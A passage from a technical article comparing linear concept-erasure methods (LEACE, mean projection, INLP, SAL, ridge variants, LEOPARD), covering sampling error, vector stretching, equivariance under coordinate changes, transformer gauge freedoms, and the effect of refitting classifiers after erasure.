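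He and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, using vectors with 768 coordinates. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUC was exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, but 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, depending on the model that produced the vectors. This is about what theory predicts. Each eraser had roughly 93,000 photographs to learn from, and for two equally common classes the squared length of the whitened error is about 4d/n, or 0.033. With normally distributed data, an ideal linear classifier could then reach an AUC of 0.55. (The agreement is partly luck. Many of the attributes were unbalanced, which increases the error, while the actual classifiers had limited training data and couldn't exploit it fully.)

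LEACE removes less of the label information when it is fitted on smaller samples. In the document collections of Kiepura and colleagues, linear classifiers still reached AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.66 on new documents after erasure. On the fitting data, LEACE had reduced the cross-covariance to a few millionths of its original size, and to less than 10⁻¹⁴ when the fits were repeated in double precision. The failure on new documents therefore came from sampling error rather than numerical error.

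Erasure is hardest when a class is rare. He and colleagues also fitted a variant of LEACE that equalizes the class means separately for X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. Among those without one, only about 100 images in each fitting set showed a chest tube. After erasure, a logistic regression still detected the tube in new images from that group with an AUC of 0.651. When they fitted the eraser on the released images themselves, the AUC was 0.502 in one group and 0.483 in the other.

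### How far a vector can stretch

An orthogonal projection never lengthens a vector, because the vector is the hypotenuse of a right triangle and its projection is one of the legs. With an oblique projection, the output can be the hypotenuse. Take a unit vector e in the plane of δ and w, at right angles to δ. LEACE moves e parallel to δ until it is at right angles to w. The vector e and its displacement are then the legs, and the output is the hypotenuse. The angle between e and the output equals θ, the angle between δ and w, so the output has length

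1/cos θ.

No other unit vector ends up longer, because LEACE deletes any component along δ and leaves any component orthogonal to both δ and w unchanged.

In the running example, θ is 45 degrees and the largest stretch is √2. For the two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 100 and 1 and δ = (10, 1), θ is about 79 degrees and the largest stretch is 5.05. In general, the stretch is at most (κ+1)/(2√κ), where κ is the condition number of Σ. For κ = 768, this bound is about 14. The bound is the square root of the limit on the ratio of mean projection's edit to LEACE's.

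### Why hidden states diverged

The early experiments in *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of a language model, fitting each eraser on vectors that had already passed through the earlier erasers. At certain layers of some models, the erasers stretched the vectors until the model produced invalid numbers. SAL, which is an orthogonal projection, never caused this, although it damaged the models' predictions more on average.

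Their remedy mixes the two kinds of projection. After computing LEACE's matrix P, they calculate the total variance of the edited data, tr(PΣPᵀ). If it exceeds the original tr(Σ), they replace P by

P′ = αP + (1−α)Q,

where Q is the orthogonal projection with the same kernel, and choose α so that the total variance stays the same. Both P and Q send Σ_XZ to zero, so P′ does too, and the label remains guarded. The edit size is a convex function of the matrix, which ensures that P′ makes no larger an edit than Q. They report that this solved the problem in practice.

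It is odd that this test was ever needed. Since Pδ = 0 and Σw = δ, multiplying out gives

PΣPᵀ = Σ − δδᵀ/(wᵀδ).

When computed exactly, LEACE cannot increase the variance of the data it is fitted on in any direction, even with several classes. Belrose and colleagues attribute the divergence to singular values above 1, which explains how individual vectors can grow but not how the total variance could.

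This paragraph is inference. One possible cause of the norm growth is that the inputs differed from the fitting data. Applying the same projection a second time has no further effect, but each layer has its own projection, so unusual vectors could be stretched repeatedly. However, the remedy changes P only when the total variance rises according to the statistics used for fitting, so it would not have helped if those statistics had shown no rise. Sampling error can't trigger this test, because the identity above holds for any estimates of δ and Σ, provided the software uses the same ones throughout. A clean truncation of small variances can't trigger it either, because it leaves the affected directions unchanged.

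That makes rounding error the most likely cause. Single-precision numbers are accurate to about one part in ten million. If the largest variance is more than ten million times the smallest, the computed value of the smallest is mostly rounding error. The computed v may then differ so much from w that the identity fails.

### The ridge family

A gentler way to stabilize the inverse is to add a constant λ to every variance before inverting:

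v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ.

This is the direction of a ridge probe, which turns from w towards δ as λ grows. The projection is therefore LEACE at λ = 0 and approaches mean projection for large λ. Every projection in this family guards the label, because each moves points along δ.

In the running example, the projection puts every point on the line with slope 1/(1+λ), and the edit size is 1 + (λ/(1+λ))². With λ = 1, the slope is ½ and the edit size is 1.25, compared with 1 for LEACE and 2 for mean projection.

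The ridge family gives the best possible trade-off between edit size and stretch. Scale v so that vᵀδ = 1. The edit size is then ‖δ‖²vᵀΣv, and the square of the largest stretch is ‖δ‖²‖v‖². The ridge formula minimizes vᵀΣv + λ‖v‖², so it minimizes

edit size + λ · (largest stretch)².

For a binary label, then, no other projection that removes only δ has a smaller edit without also having a larger stretch. The mixture P′ reaches the same trade-off in two dimensions, where all such projections form a single family, but in higher dimensions it generally does worse. These are the values for variances 100 and 1 and δ = (10, 1):

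| λ | Edit size | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (LEACE) | 50.5 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 3.44 |
| 10 | 84.3 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1.005 |
| Infinite (mean projection) | 99.0 | 1 |

Here λ = 1 removes about a third of the stretch and enlarges the edit by 11%.

The ridge family can't increase the total variance of the fitting data either. Its projection is the exact LEACE map for the covariance Σ + λI, so it reduces the trace of that matrix by the corresponding edit size, which is at least λ. To get back to Σ, subtract λ·tr(PPᵀ), which is at least λ(d−1). Since tr(Σ + λI) is tr(Σ) + λd, what remains is at most tr(Σ). Adding λ also brings the largest and smallest variances closer together in relative terms, so rounding does less damage. (The price is that the result now depends on the choice of coordinates.)

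Statisticians usually reach the same family through shrinkage, which averages the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity and is equivalent to adding λ, up to an overall scale. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) notes that shrinkage can easily guarantee an invertible matrix, but that the amount of shrinkage strongly affects the quality of the estimate. The usual formulas give the amount that makes the covariance estimate most accurate, which need not give the smallest edit. For concept erasure, it makes more sense to choose λ by edit size on held-out examples. This choice doesn't require labels, because every λ erases the same estimated δ.

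Ridge regularization cannot prevent the total erasure that Tello Ayala and colleagues described, because its parameter λ doesn't change the rank of the cross-covariance Σ_XZ. They therefore distinguish exact LEACE, which they use in their theoretical example, from the regularized version they apply to learned vectors.

Users of LEACE software may not know whether it computes exact LEACE or a modified version. The README that Ecosyste.ms reproduces doesn't mention shrinkage or any limit on the covariance after erasure, but Kiepura and colleagues write that their final maps include "LEACE's numerical constraints", without listing them. A user can test for such changes by comparing the edit size on the fitting data with the drop in total variance. The two are equal for exact LEACE. In the running example, the ridge projection with λ = 1 has an edit size of 1.25 and reduces the variance by 1.75.

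### Distances between points

The best remaining argument for orthogonal projections is geometric. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) introduced LEOPARD, a method meant to defeat nonlinear classifiers as well as linear ones. It learns an orthogonal projection of a chosen rank r that makes the whole distribution of the edited vectors, not only the mean, as similar as possible across classes. They write that they chose an orthogonal projection because it preserves the distances between embeddings.

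Mean projection preserves the distance between points that don't differ along δ and shortens the others. An oblique projection preserves the distance between points whose difference lies in its range, and it can shorten or lengthen the others. In the running example, mean projection preserves one of the six distances between points and shortens five. LEACE's oblique projection preserves two, shortens three and lengthens one, from 2 to 2√2.

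On average, exact LEACE preserves distances at least as well as an orthogonal projection. The mean squared distance between two random points is twice the total variance, so each method reduces it by twice its edit size, and exact LEACE's edit is no larger. An orthogonal projection does guarantee that no distance grows, even for inputs unlike the fitting data. A fixed rank matters more for LEOPARD than this guarantee, because it stops the training from succeeding trivially by sending every point to the same place. An oblique projection of fixed rank would prevent that too.

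LEOPARD alone has trouble removing strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested a two-stage version. The first stage applies what they call an orthogonalized LEACE projection, which removes one fewer dimension than there are classes. For a binary label, this must be mean projection, because no other orthogonal projection of rank d−1 guards the label. The second stage runs LEOPARD on the remaining dimensions.

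They compared both versions with FaRM and KRaM, which erase concepts by training neural networks to transform the vectors. For GloVe word vectors, they measured how well a neural network could still predict gender, how far each word's nearest half of the vocabulary stayed the same (0.5 is chance), and how well similarities between words agreed with human ratings:

| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Neighbour overlap | Agreement with human ratings |
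|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 100.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, rank 75 | 57.3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Two-stage LEOPARD, rank 125 | 51.8 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The two-stage version hid gender best and kept the most neighbours, but an overlap of 0.76 is far from the strict preservation of local structure that the paper claims. The comparison also doesn't test orthogonal projections against oblique ones, because both competing methods are nonlinear.

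On BERT vectors of biographies, two-stage LEOPARD with rank 150 reduced a neural network's accuracy on gender to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected by chance. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, whereas KRaM reduced it to 51.4% and left gender accuracy at 56.4%. The neural erasers did better on tweets labelled by dialect. FaRM reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%, while two-stage LEOPARD with rank 15 left them at 57.2% and 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of linear maps, which may have to delete a large subspace to hide a concept that the vectors encode nonlinearly.

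## What changes when the representation space is linearly transformed

Ridge regularization makes an eraser depend on the coordinates of the vectors, and exact LEACE has no such dependence. To see what this means, suppose someone replaces every vector x by Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. No information disappears, because multiplying by A⁻¹ recovers x. Linear probes also predict exactly as before. A probe with weights w gives x the score wᵀx, and a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives Ax the same score, because (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀAx = wᵀx. (A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹.)

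It seems natural to expect erasure to agree too. An eraser is equivariant if transforming the data and then erasing gives the same result as erasing and then transforming. Let P be its matrix for the original data and P_A its matrix for the transformed data. Equivariance then means P_A·A = AP, or

P_A = APA⁻¹.

LEACE satisfies this for every invertible A. INLP, R-LACE, SAL and mean projection generally satisfy it only when A is a rotation, a reflection or a uniform scaling.

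### How the mean difference and the probe vector move

The mean of AX is A times the mean of X, so the mean difference changes from δ to Aδ. The covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ, and the new probe vector is therefore

(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹δ = A⁻ᵀw.

The product wᵀδ stays the same. Substituting the new vectors into LEACE's binary formula gives

P_A = I − Aδ(A⁻ᵀw)ᵀ/(wᵀδ) = I − AδwᵀA⁻¹/(wᵀδ) = APA⁻¹.

The same holds for any number of classes. LEACE's kernel is the column space of Σ_XZ, and its range is the set of vectors x with Σ_XZᵀΣ⁻¹x = 0. Multiplying the data by A multiplies both subspaces by A, and these two subspaces determine the projection.

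The two rules differ because δ and w are different kinds of object, although software stores both as lists of d numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes displacements, which can be added to a representation, from probes, which measure it. The paper proves that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that turns probes into displacements consistently under every A is the one that turns every probe into zero.

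A two-dimensional example shows why. The probe w = (1, 0) reads the first coordinate. Doubling the second coordinate does not change this probe, and neither does adding a nonzero multiple of the first coordinate to the second. A displacement that depended only on w would therefore have to stay the same under both transformations. But the doubling changes any displacement with a nonzero second component, and the addition changes any displacement with a nonzero first component, so only the zero displacement stays the same under both.

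LEACE's formula uses δ as the displacement and w as the probe. Mean projection uses δ for both, and INLP uses w for both. Converting between a probe and a displacement requires an inner product. The covariance matrix Σ defines one that converts w into δ, since Σw = δ, and this conversion works in any coordinates because Σ changes along with the data.

### Mean projection and INLP in other coordinates

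To compare two coordinate systems, we can erase in the new one and then multiply by A⁻¹ to return to the old one. With M = AᵀA, this gives:

| Method | Moves points along | Measures them with | Result in the original coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | δ | Mδ | I − δ(Mδ)ᵀ/(δᵀMδ) |
| One round of INLP | M⁻¹w | w | I − M⁻¹wwᵀ/(wᵀM⁻¹w) |
| LEACE | δ | w | I − δwᵀ/(wᵀδ) |

The kernel of mean projection is the span of δ in every coordinate system, so mean projection always guards the label, but its range depends on the coordinates. The range can be any hyperplane that doesn't contain δ, because every vector v with vᵀδ > 0 equals Mδ for some invertible A, where M = AᵀA. Every projection that removes only δ is therefore the mean projection in some coordinate system.

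The projection in INLP's first round has the opposite problem. It keeps the right range, the vectors orthogonal to w, but its kernel changes, so whether one round erases the label depends on the coordinates.

Whitening means choosing A so that M = Σ⁻¹. Then Mδ = w and M⁻¹w = δ, so all three rows of the table become the same. In whitened coordinates, mean projection and a single round of least-squares INLP are both equivalent to LEACE.

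For a particular dataset, mean projection agrees in the two coordinate systems exactly when δ is an eigenvector of AᵀA, and INLP's first round agrees when w is. Agreement for every dataset requires AᵀA to be a multiple of the identity, which leaves only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. Even standardization, the routine step of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, usually changes the result of both methods. (It doesn't change mean projection if δ lies along one of the coordinate axes.)

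An unregularized probe trained after mean projection performs equally well in every coordinate system, because the projection always merges the same points. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) uses this kind of probe to summarize a model's concepts. It scores how much two concepts interfere by erasing one with LEACE and measuring how much worse a new probe predicts the other, and it reports that the summary is invariant to reparameterization. With unregularized probes, mean projection would give the same interference scores, but scores from one round of INLP would depend on the coordinates.

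### A worked transformation

In the running example, let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which maps (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x2). The four points become (3, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−3, −2), and δ changes from (0, 2) to (2, 2). Mean projection now removes the direction (1, 1). It sends both (3, 2) and (1, 0) to (½, −½), which corresponds to (1, −½) in the original coordinates.

| Original point | Mean projection | Mean projection after A, carried back | LEACE, with or without A |
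|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, −½) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −½) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, ½) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, ½) | (−1, −1) |

When mapped back to the original coordinates, mean projection sends (x1, x2) to (x1, −x1/2). Its edit size there rises from 2 to 3.25, while LEACE's stays at 1.

For LEACE, the probe vector changes from (−2, 2) to (−2, 4), and the projection matrix becomes [[2, −2], [1, −1]]. This matrix sends both (3, 2) and (1, 0) to (2, 1), which is A times (1, 1).

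With A, INLP's first round still puts every point on the line x2 = x1, but both coordinates become X1 + 0.6Z instead of X1 + 0.5Z. A linear predictor can then cut the squared error by 26% instead of 20%.

Mean projection still makes larger edits than LEACE when the edits are measured in the new coordinates. LEACE has an edit size of 2, and the mean projection computed in the new coordinates has an edit size of 6.5. Even the mean projection computed in the old coordinates makes a smaller edit than that, with a size of 4.

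### The smallest edit in every coordinate system

LEACE's equivariance follows from its optimality under every quadratic norm. Minimizing the edit size in the new coordinates is the same as minimizing it in the old coordinates under the norm defined by M = AᵀA. The same map is optimal for every M, so the solution in the old coordinates doesn't depend on A.

The converse also holds, because every symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues can be written as AᵀA. An equivariant eraser that makes the smallest Euclidean edit in every coordinate system therefore also makes the smallest edit under the norm defined by any such M.

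Both properties come from the regression that replaces each coordinate with the closest weighted sum of coordinates that is uncorrelated with the label. A change of coordinates alters the weights used to write each sum, but it doesn't change the set of sums, their variances, or their covariances with the label.

The proof applies to exact LEACE, but not to LEACE with a ridge penalty, which replaces Σ with Σ + λI. After the transformation, the penalized covariance is AΣAᵀ + λI, but equivariance would require AΣAᵀ + λAAᵀ. If the data don't vary in every direction, exact LEACE is still equivariant on the data it was fitted to, but its edit to a new point outside the subspace those data occupy can depend on the coordinate system.

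### Why the number of INLP rounds is not a property of the concept

Researchers sometimes take the number of INLP rounds as the number of dimensions in which a model represents a concept. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), Joseph, Garrido and colleagues similarly counted how many orthogonal probes they could train before performance fell to chance. Jin, Dong and colleagues prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) that an invertible change of coordinates can change such a count.

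Their simplest case has two independent, normally distributed variables, S and N. The label is the sign of S, and the representation is

X_a = (S + aN, N).

The number a controls a shear, which slides points sideways in proportion to N. For every a, a single weighted sum of the coordinates recovers S, and removing one direction is enough to make X_a independent of the label. δ points along (1, 0), while the least-squares probe points along (1, −a) because it subtracts aN. The two directions agree only when a = 0, and INLP then finishes in one round. For any other a, the first round leaves some label information, and the second removes the only remaining direction. A ridge penalty of any finite size doesn't change the number of rounds.

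The exact count jumps from one to two however small a is, but the trace left by the first round does not jump. Without a ridge penalty, that trace explains a share

(2/π)a²/(a² + (1 + a²)²)

of the label's variance. This is 13% for a = 1 and 0.6% for a = 0.1, compared with 64% before erasure. With a small shear, a practical stopping rule based on accuracy could still stop after one round.

In higher dimensions, the number of rounds can vary much more. Exact least-squares INLP needs one round for each eigenspace of Σ in which δ has a component, and a suitable A can make that number anything from 1 to d. Jin and colleagues tested a related case with eight coordinates and a two-part numerical target that required removing only two dimensions. Removing one direction per round, they needed two rounds in orthogonal coordinates and eight in each of 200 other coordinate systems, including the mildest,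 which stretched one direction only three times as much as another.

They also prove a version for probes with r outputs, where each round removes r directions. A shear raises the total number of removed dimensions from r to 2r, which is the entire space in their construction. With two outputs, as in the video study, the total rises from two to four.

#### Carrying the metric along

Jin and colleagues also identify what would make the whole procedure equivariant. In each round, their general eraser replaces x by

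x − Gw(wᵀx)/(wᵀGw),

where G is a fixed symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, which they call a metric. G = I gives INLP. With G = Σ and a least-squares probe, Gw is δ, and the first round is LEACE.

If a user changes the coordinates by A and also replaces G by AGAᵀ, the new displacement is AGAᵀA⁻ᵀw = AGw, which is A times the old one, and wᵀGw stays the same. The edited vectors in the two coordinate systems therefore still differ only by A. The same argument applies to each later probe, so every round matches and the final count is the same.

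The covariance matrix follows this rule automatically when the user recomputes it from the transformed data, but the identity matrix used by INLP does not. Replacing I with AAᵀ would keep INLP consistent. However, this amounts to always erasing in the original coordinates, so the user would need to know which coordinates those were. Jin and colleagues stress that their result does not single out covariance as the metric that reflects meaning, since any metric transformed by the same rule gives consistent answers.

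Several common practices break the consistency:

- Fitting a ridge probe separately in each coordinate system penalizes different weights, because ‖w‖² is not the same as ‖A⁻ᵀw‖². The penalty has to change along with the coordinates.
- After the first round, the vectors no longer vary in every direction, so many weight vectors give the same predictions. A pseudoinverse picks the shortest, and which one is shortest depends on the coordinates.
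- Shrinking the covariance matrix towards the identity, or raising its smallest eigenvalues to a minimum value, brings the original problem back.

#### Experiments with finite data

To find out whether the effect survives ordinary training, Jin and colleagues copied the stopping procedure of the video study. Their probes predicted the sine and cosine of an angle from a four-dimensional representation. They counted a round only if the probe explained at least 10% of the variance on held-out data with an average angular error of at most 80 degrees, and they stopped after eight rounds in any case. These are the average counts over 20 runs:

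| Examples | No shear | Shear with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.80 | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 2.95 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 | 5.75 |

With 4,000 examples, every run without a shear stopped after one round, and every run with a shear of 0.5 or more went on to a second. A shear of 0.25 made no difference. With 500 examples, sampling error produced extra rounds even without a shear.

The probes did not remove new directions in every round, since an average of 5.75 rounds at two directions per round would have removed more than eleven directions from a four-dimensional space. This probably happened because the probes' weights started at random values instead of zero.

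They then tested V-JEPA2, Meta's video model, whose vectors have 1,024 coordinates. The label was whether a hand in a photograph was touching an object. They transformed the vectors, standardized them, ran ten rounds of erasure with logistic probes, and returned the edited vectors to the original coordinates before testing them. The test classifier's AUC was 0.599 without a transformation, 0.791 when A stretched some directions ten times as much as others, and 0.853 when the factor was 100. So the standardization that many practitioners apply before probing did not remove the dependence on coordinates.

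The results after twenty random rotations matched the original results, as the theory predicts. When Jin and colleagues used the exact covariance matrix as the metric, they tested only transformations that rescale each coordinate separately. The AUC after ten rounds was 0.518 for all of them.

They also trained and tuned a new classifier for every transformation. Before erasure, its AUC was 0.822 in all coordinate systems. After ten rounds of erasure, its average AUC was 0.665 in the original coordinates and 0.776 in five transformed ones, and it was higher in the transformed coordinates in all 25 comparisons. They describe these image tests as exploratory because they had already used much of the data, but the proofs don't rely on the tests.

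A signal that survives erasure doesn't show that the concept has more dimensions than were erased. In simulated data with 1,024 coordinates and a label that depended on only one, the label could still be predicted on new data with an AUC of 0.881 after mean projection fitted to 100 examples, and 0.572 when it was fitted to 8,000. Anyone who kept erasing until the signal disappeared would have mistaken sampling error for further dimensions of the concept.

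### Which transformations leave a network unchanged

Equivariance under every invertible A matters in practice because real networks often permit such changes, as Cain (2026) points out in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. If the next operation multiplies x by a weight matrix B, then replacing x by Ax and B by BA⁻¹ leaves the product the same. Cain calls this a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a choice of description that has no observable effect.

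Cain inserted such transformations before the final classifier of two trained networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The predictions stayed identical, but the cosine similarity between two vectors changed by an average of 0.13 for the digits and 0.05 for the photographs. In both networks, the ten nearest neighbours of a vector before and after the change had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.72. (That is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number in either set, so one or two of the ten neighbours changed.)

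This freedom is complete only where the next operation is linear, and an elementwise nonlinearity restricts it. For example, ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, so a transformation just before it can reorder the coordinates or multiply each one by a positive number, but it cannot mix them. Rescaling the coordinates by different amounts is still enough to change the results of mean projection and INLP.

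In a transformer, the effect of a linear transformation depends on where the researcher reads the vectors. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and a normalization step rescales this sum before the next layer uses it. *ARO* (2026) shows that RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, commutes with rotations. Rotating the whole stream therefore doesn't change the model's function, provided the embeddings, all the layers and the output head use the same rotation. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends this to LayerNorm, an older normalization, by moving its centring and scaling into the neighbouring weight matrices.

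If the learned scaling factors stay inside the normalization, even fewer transformations remain. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), a model with RMSNorm then permits reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs, while GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, permits reordering but not independent sign flips. These transformations all preserve lengths and angles, so mean projection and INLP are already consistent under the changes the architecture allows in the residual stream, and LEACE's wider equivariance gives it no advantage there.

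Just after normalization, individual coordinates can be rescaled without changing the network's function. The last step of normalization multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and a weight matrix comes next, so doubling one factor can be offset by halving the corresponding column of the matrix. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues applied their erasers at this point in every layer. Two copies of a model that compute exactly the same function can give different results there under SAL, but not under exact LEACE.

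Attention allows still more freedom. A transformer uses the inner product of a query vector and a key vector to decide how much one word attends to another. Yao and colleagues note that multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves these products unchanged. Rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates according to a word's position, normally limits Λ to rotating and scaling each pair separately, but this can still change angles. Their example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two functionally identical copies of a model could therefore discard different words.

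Their remedy is to measure the distance between two keys by the mean squared change in the attention score when one replaces the other. This distance is the same in both copies because it depends only on the attention scores the network computes from the keys.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a metric on a language model's output space. The model scores each possible next word y after a text x by the inner product λ(x)ᵀγ(y), where λ(x) is the final vector for the text and γ(y) is a vector for the word. Replacing γ by Aγ and λ by A⁻ᵀλ, for an invertible matrix A, leaves every score unchanged. The training objective depends only on the scores, so it can't determine the right inner product between two word vectors.

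Park and colleagues therefore add a principle. If two concepts can vary freely, such as English or French and male or female, their directions should be at right angles. They call an inner product with this property causal. To estimate one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This leaves d free parameters, which they have no principle for choosing. They take the simplest option,

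⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′,

which amounts to whitening the word vectors.

The formula resembles LEACE's, but its covariance matrix, Cov(γ), counts every word in the vocabulary once, whereas LEACE's Σ describes the representations of a collection of texts. Park and colleagues want to exclude accidental correlations, as when the French texts in a collection are mostly about men. LEACE must account for these correlations, because guardedness concerns what a classifier can predict from that collection.

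We can build an eraser from this inner product. Moving a text vector by δ changes the score of word y by δᵀγ(y), and the variance of this change over the vocabulary is δᵀCδ, where C = Cov(γ). Using C to measure lengths and angles gives the projection

I − δ(Cδ)ᵀ/(δᵀCδ).

The C-based projection removes δ, so it guards the label. It is also equivariant when γ and λ change together, because C changes with them. Equivariance alone is therefore not a reason to choose LEACE over it. But because δᵀCδ is a quadratic norm, LEACE makes the smaller average edit even by this measure. The C-based projection, however, never lengthens a vector by this measure, which LEACE can't guarantee.

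The evidence for the causal inner product comes from the output layer. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, using pairs of words such as "king" and "queen", and found consistent directions for all but one. Under their inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles. They also converted the male–female direction for words into a vector to add to the representations of texts. Adding it raised the score of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the score of "King" relative to "king". They did not study the intermediate layers, where researchers usually apply erasure.

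Later papers have adopted the idea. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to put text and word vectors in a single space. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a method for extracting interpretable features from word vectors found meaningful ones only after this kind of whitening.

The right angles are weaker evidence. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found them almost everywhere, including where the theory says they should not appear. LLaMA-2's word vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so two random directions are typically close to perpendicular, with a cosine of about 1/64 in magnitude.

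### Whether the trained coordinates carry meaning

Training produces one particular set of weights, and we need not treat its coordinates as arbitrary. Weight decay, for instance, penalizes a network with large weights more than one that computes the same function with smaller weights. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of a trained model is a fact about that model, but reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion from it should show that the same geometry appears when training starts from different random seeds, which researchers rarely do.

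Tests of whitening suggest that trained coordinates can either contain useful information about similarity or obscure it. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) compared the similarity of word and sentence vectors with human ratings. On one set of word pairs, whitening raised the correlation from 0.263 to 0.620 for GPT-2 but lowered it from 0.686 to 0.661 for word2vec. For BERT, whitening improved the results on two sets of words but lowered the score on a set of sentences from 0.633 to 0.578.

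Some applications also fix the geometry. A search engine that ranks documents by cosine similarity uses the lengths and angles in its own coordinates, so a transformation that changes them can change its rankings. Mean projection's dependence on the coordinates is not a defect for such an application, because the guarantee that no distance will grow applies to exactly the distances the search engine uses.

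Complete invariance also has a statistical drawback. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kornblith and colleagues about measures of similarity between two networks' representations. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, a measure that is invariant to every invertible linear transformation generally can't distinguish any two representations, because some such transformation turns one into the other. Exact LEACE has a similar weakness with so few examples, because its edit on the fitting data gives no information about its edit on new data. Ridge regularization avoids this by adding the assumption that the trained coordinates have roughly comparable scales. This assumption breaks equivariance but supplies information that a small sample lacks.

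## When the choice of projection changes a model's behaviour

Two erasers with the same kernel merge the same points but put them in different places. This difference can change the output of a network trained on the original vectors, because the network can't undo it. In such networks, the choice of projection can more than double the measured effect of erasing a concept. But a linear classifier trained from scratch on the edited vectors can undo the difference completely.

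### Refitting makes the projections equivalent

Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections have the same kernel, a linear classifier refitted without regularization makes the same predictions after either one. The theorem covers any model that depends on x only through the score θᵀx, such as linear or logistic regression, as long as the loss has a unique minimizer.

The proof uses a map between the two sets of edited vectors. Let P_A and P_B be projections with the same kernel and with ranges A and B, and let F send each P_A x to P_B x. F is well defined because if P_A x = P_A y, then x − y lies in the shared kernel, so P_B x = P_B y. Swapping A and B shows that F sends different points to different points. The two ranges have the same dimension, so F is an invertible linear map from A to B.

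Now take a classifier with weights θ for the vectors in A. The weights F⁻ᵀθ give the vectors in B the same scores, since

(F⁻ᵀθ)ᵀ(F P_A x) = θᵀP_A x.

Every classifier on one side therefore has a counterpart on the other with the same predictions and the same loss. If each side has only one best classifier, those two must be counterparts.

In the running example, mean projection puts two of the points at (1, 0) and LEACE puts them at (1, 1), so F sends (1, 0) to (1, 1). A classifier that puts weight 1 on the first coordinate after mean projection gives the same outputs as one that puts weight ½ on each coordinate after LEACE.

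The theorem applies to mean projection, LEACE and SAL (if SAL removes every direction in the column space of Σ_XZ), but not to INLP, which has a different kernel. It also does not cover tasks whose classes a linear classifier can separate perfectly. In that case, logistic regression without a penalty has no minimizer, because scaling up weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss, so the predictions depend on when training stops.

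### Penalties and frozen layers

Regularization breaks the equivalence because θ and F⁻ᵀθ usually have different lengths, so a penalty on length is different for each. Suppose the task in the running example is to predict X1 with a ridge penalty λ‖θ‖². After mean projection, predicting aX1 requires a weight of a on the first coordinate, which gives a penalty of λa². After LEACE, both coordinates equal X1, so a weight of a/2 on each gives the same prediction with a penalty of λa²/2. The best a is 1/(1+λ) after mean projection and 1/(1+λ/2) after LEACE. These values are 0.50 and 0.67 for λ = 1, but 0.990 and 0.995 for λ = 0.01.

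Holstege and colleagues found the same pattern in real vectors. They fine-tuned BERT to distinguish professors from other people by their biographies, erased gender from its last layer, and refitted the final classifier with various fixed penalties. They compared LEACE, SAL and their own eraser, SPLINCE, all three of which have the same kernel. The differences in accuracy shrank as the penalty decreased, and at λ = 0.0001 they were indistinguishable from zero.

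When the next layer is linear and frozen, the choice of eraser for a binary label affects its output under the same condition that erasure itself does. Every eraser whose kernel is the line along δ turns x into x − cδ, and only the number c depends on the eraser. If the layer's weights θ are orthogonal to δ, its output is the same under every such eraser as with no erasure. Otherwise, erasure shifts the output in proportion to c, so erasers with different values of c produce different outputs.

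Holstege and colleagues also compared frozen and refitted classifiers on the full set of biographies, with 28 professions. The gap in this table is the difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognizes their profession:

| Eraser | Frozen: accuracy (%) | Frozen: gap | Refitted: accuracy (%) | Refitted: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31 | 14.20 | 81.55 | 14.24 |
| SAL | 78.35 | 13.26 | 81.47 | 12.90 |
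| LEACE | 81.07 | 12.12 | 81.62 | 13.13 |
| SPLINCE | 81.11 | 12.36 | 81.64 | 13.27 |

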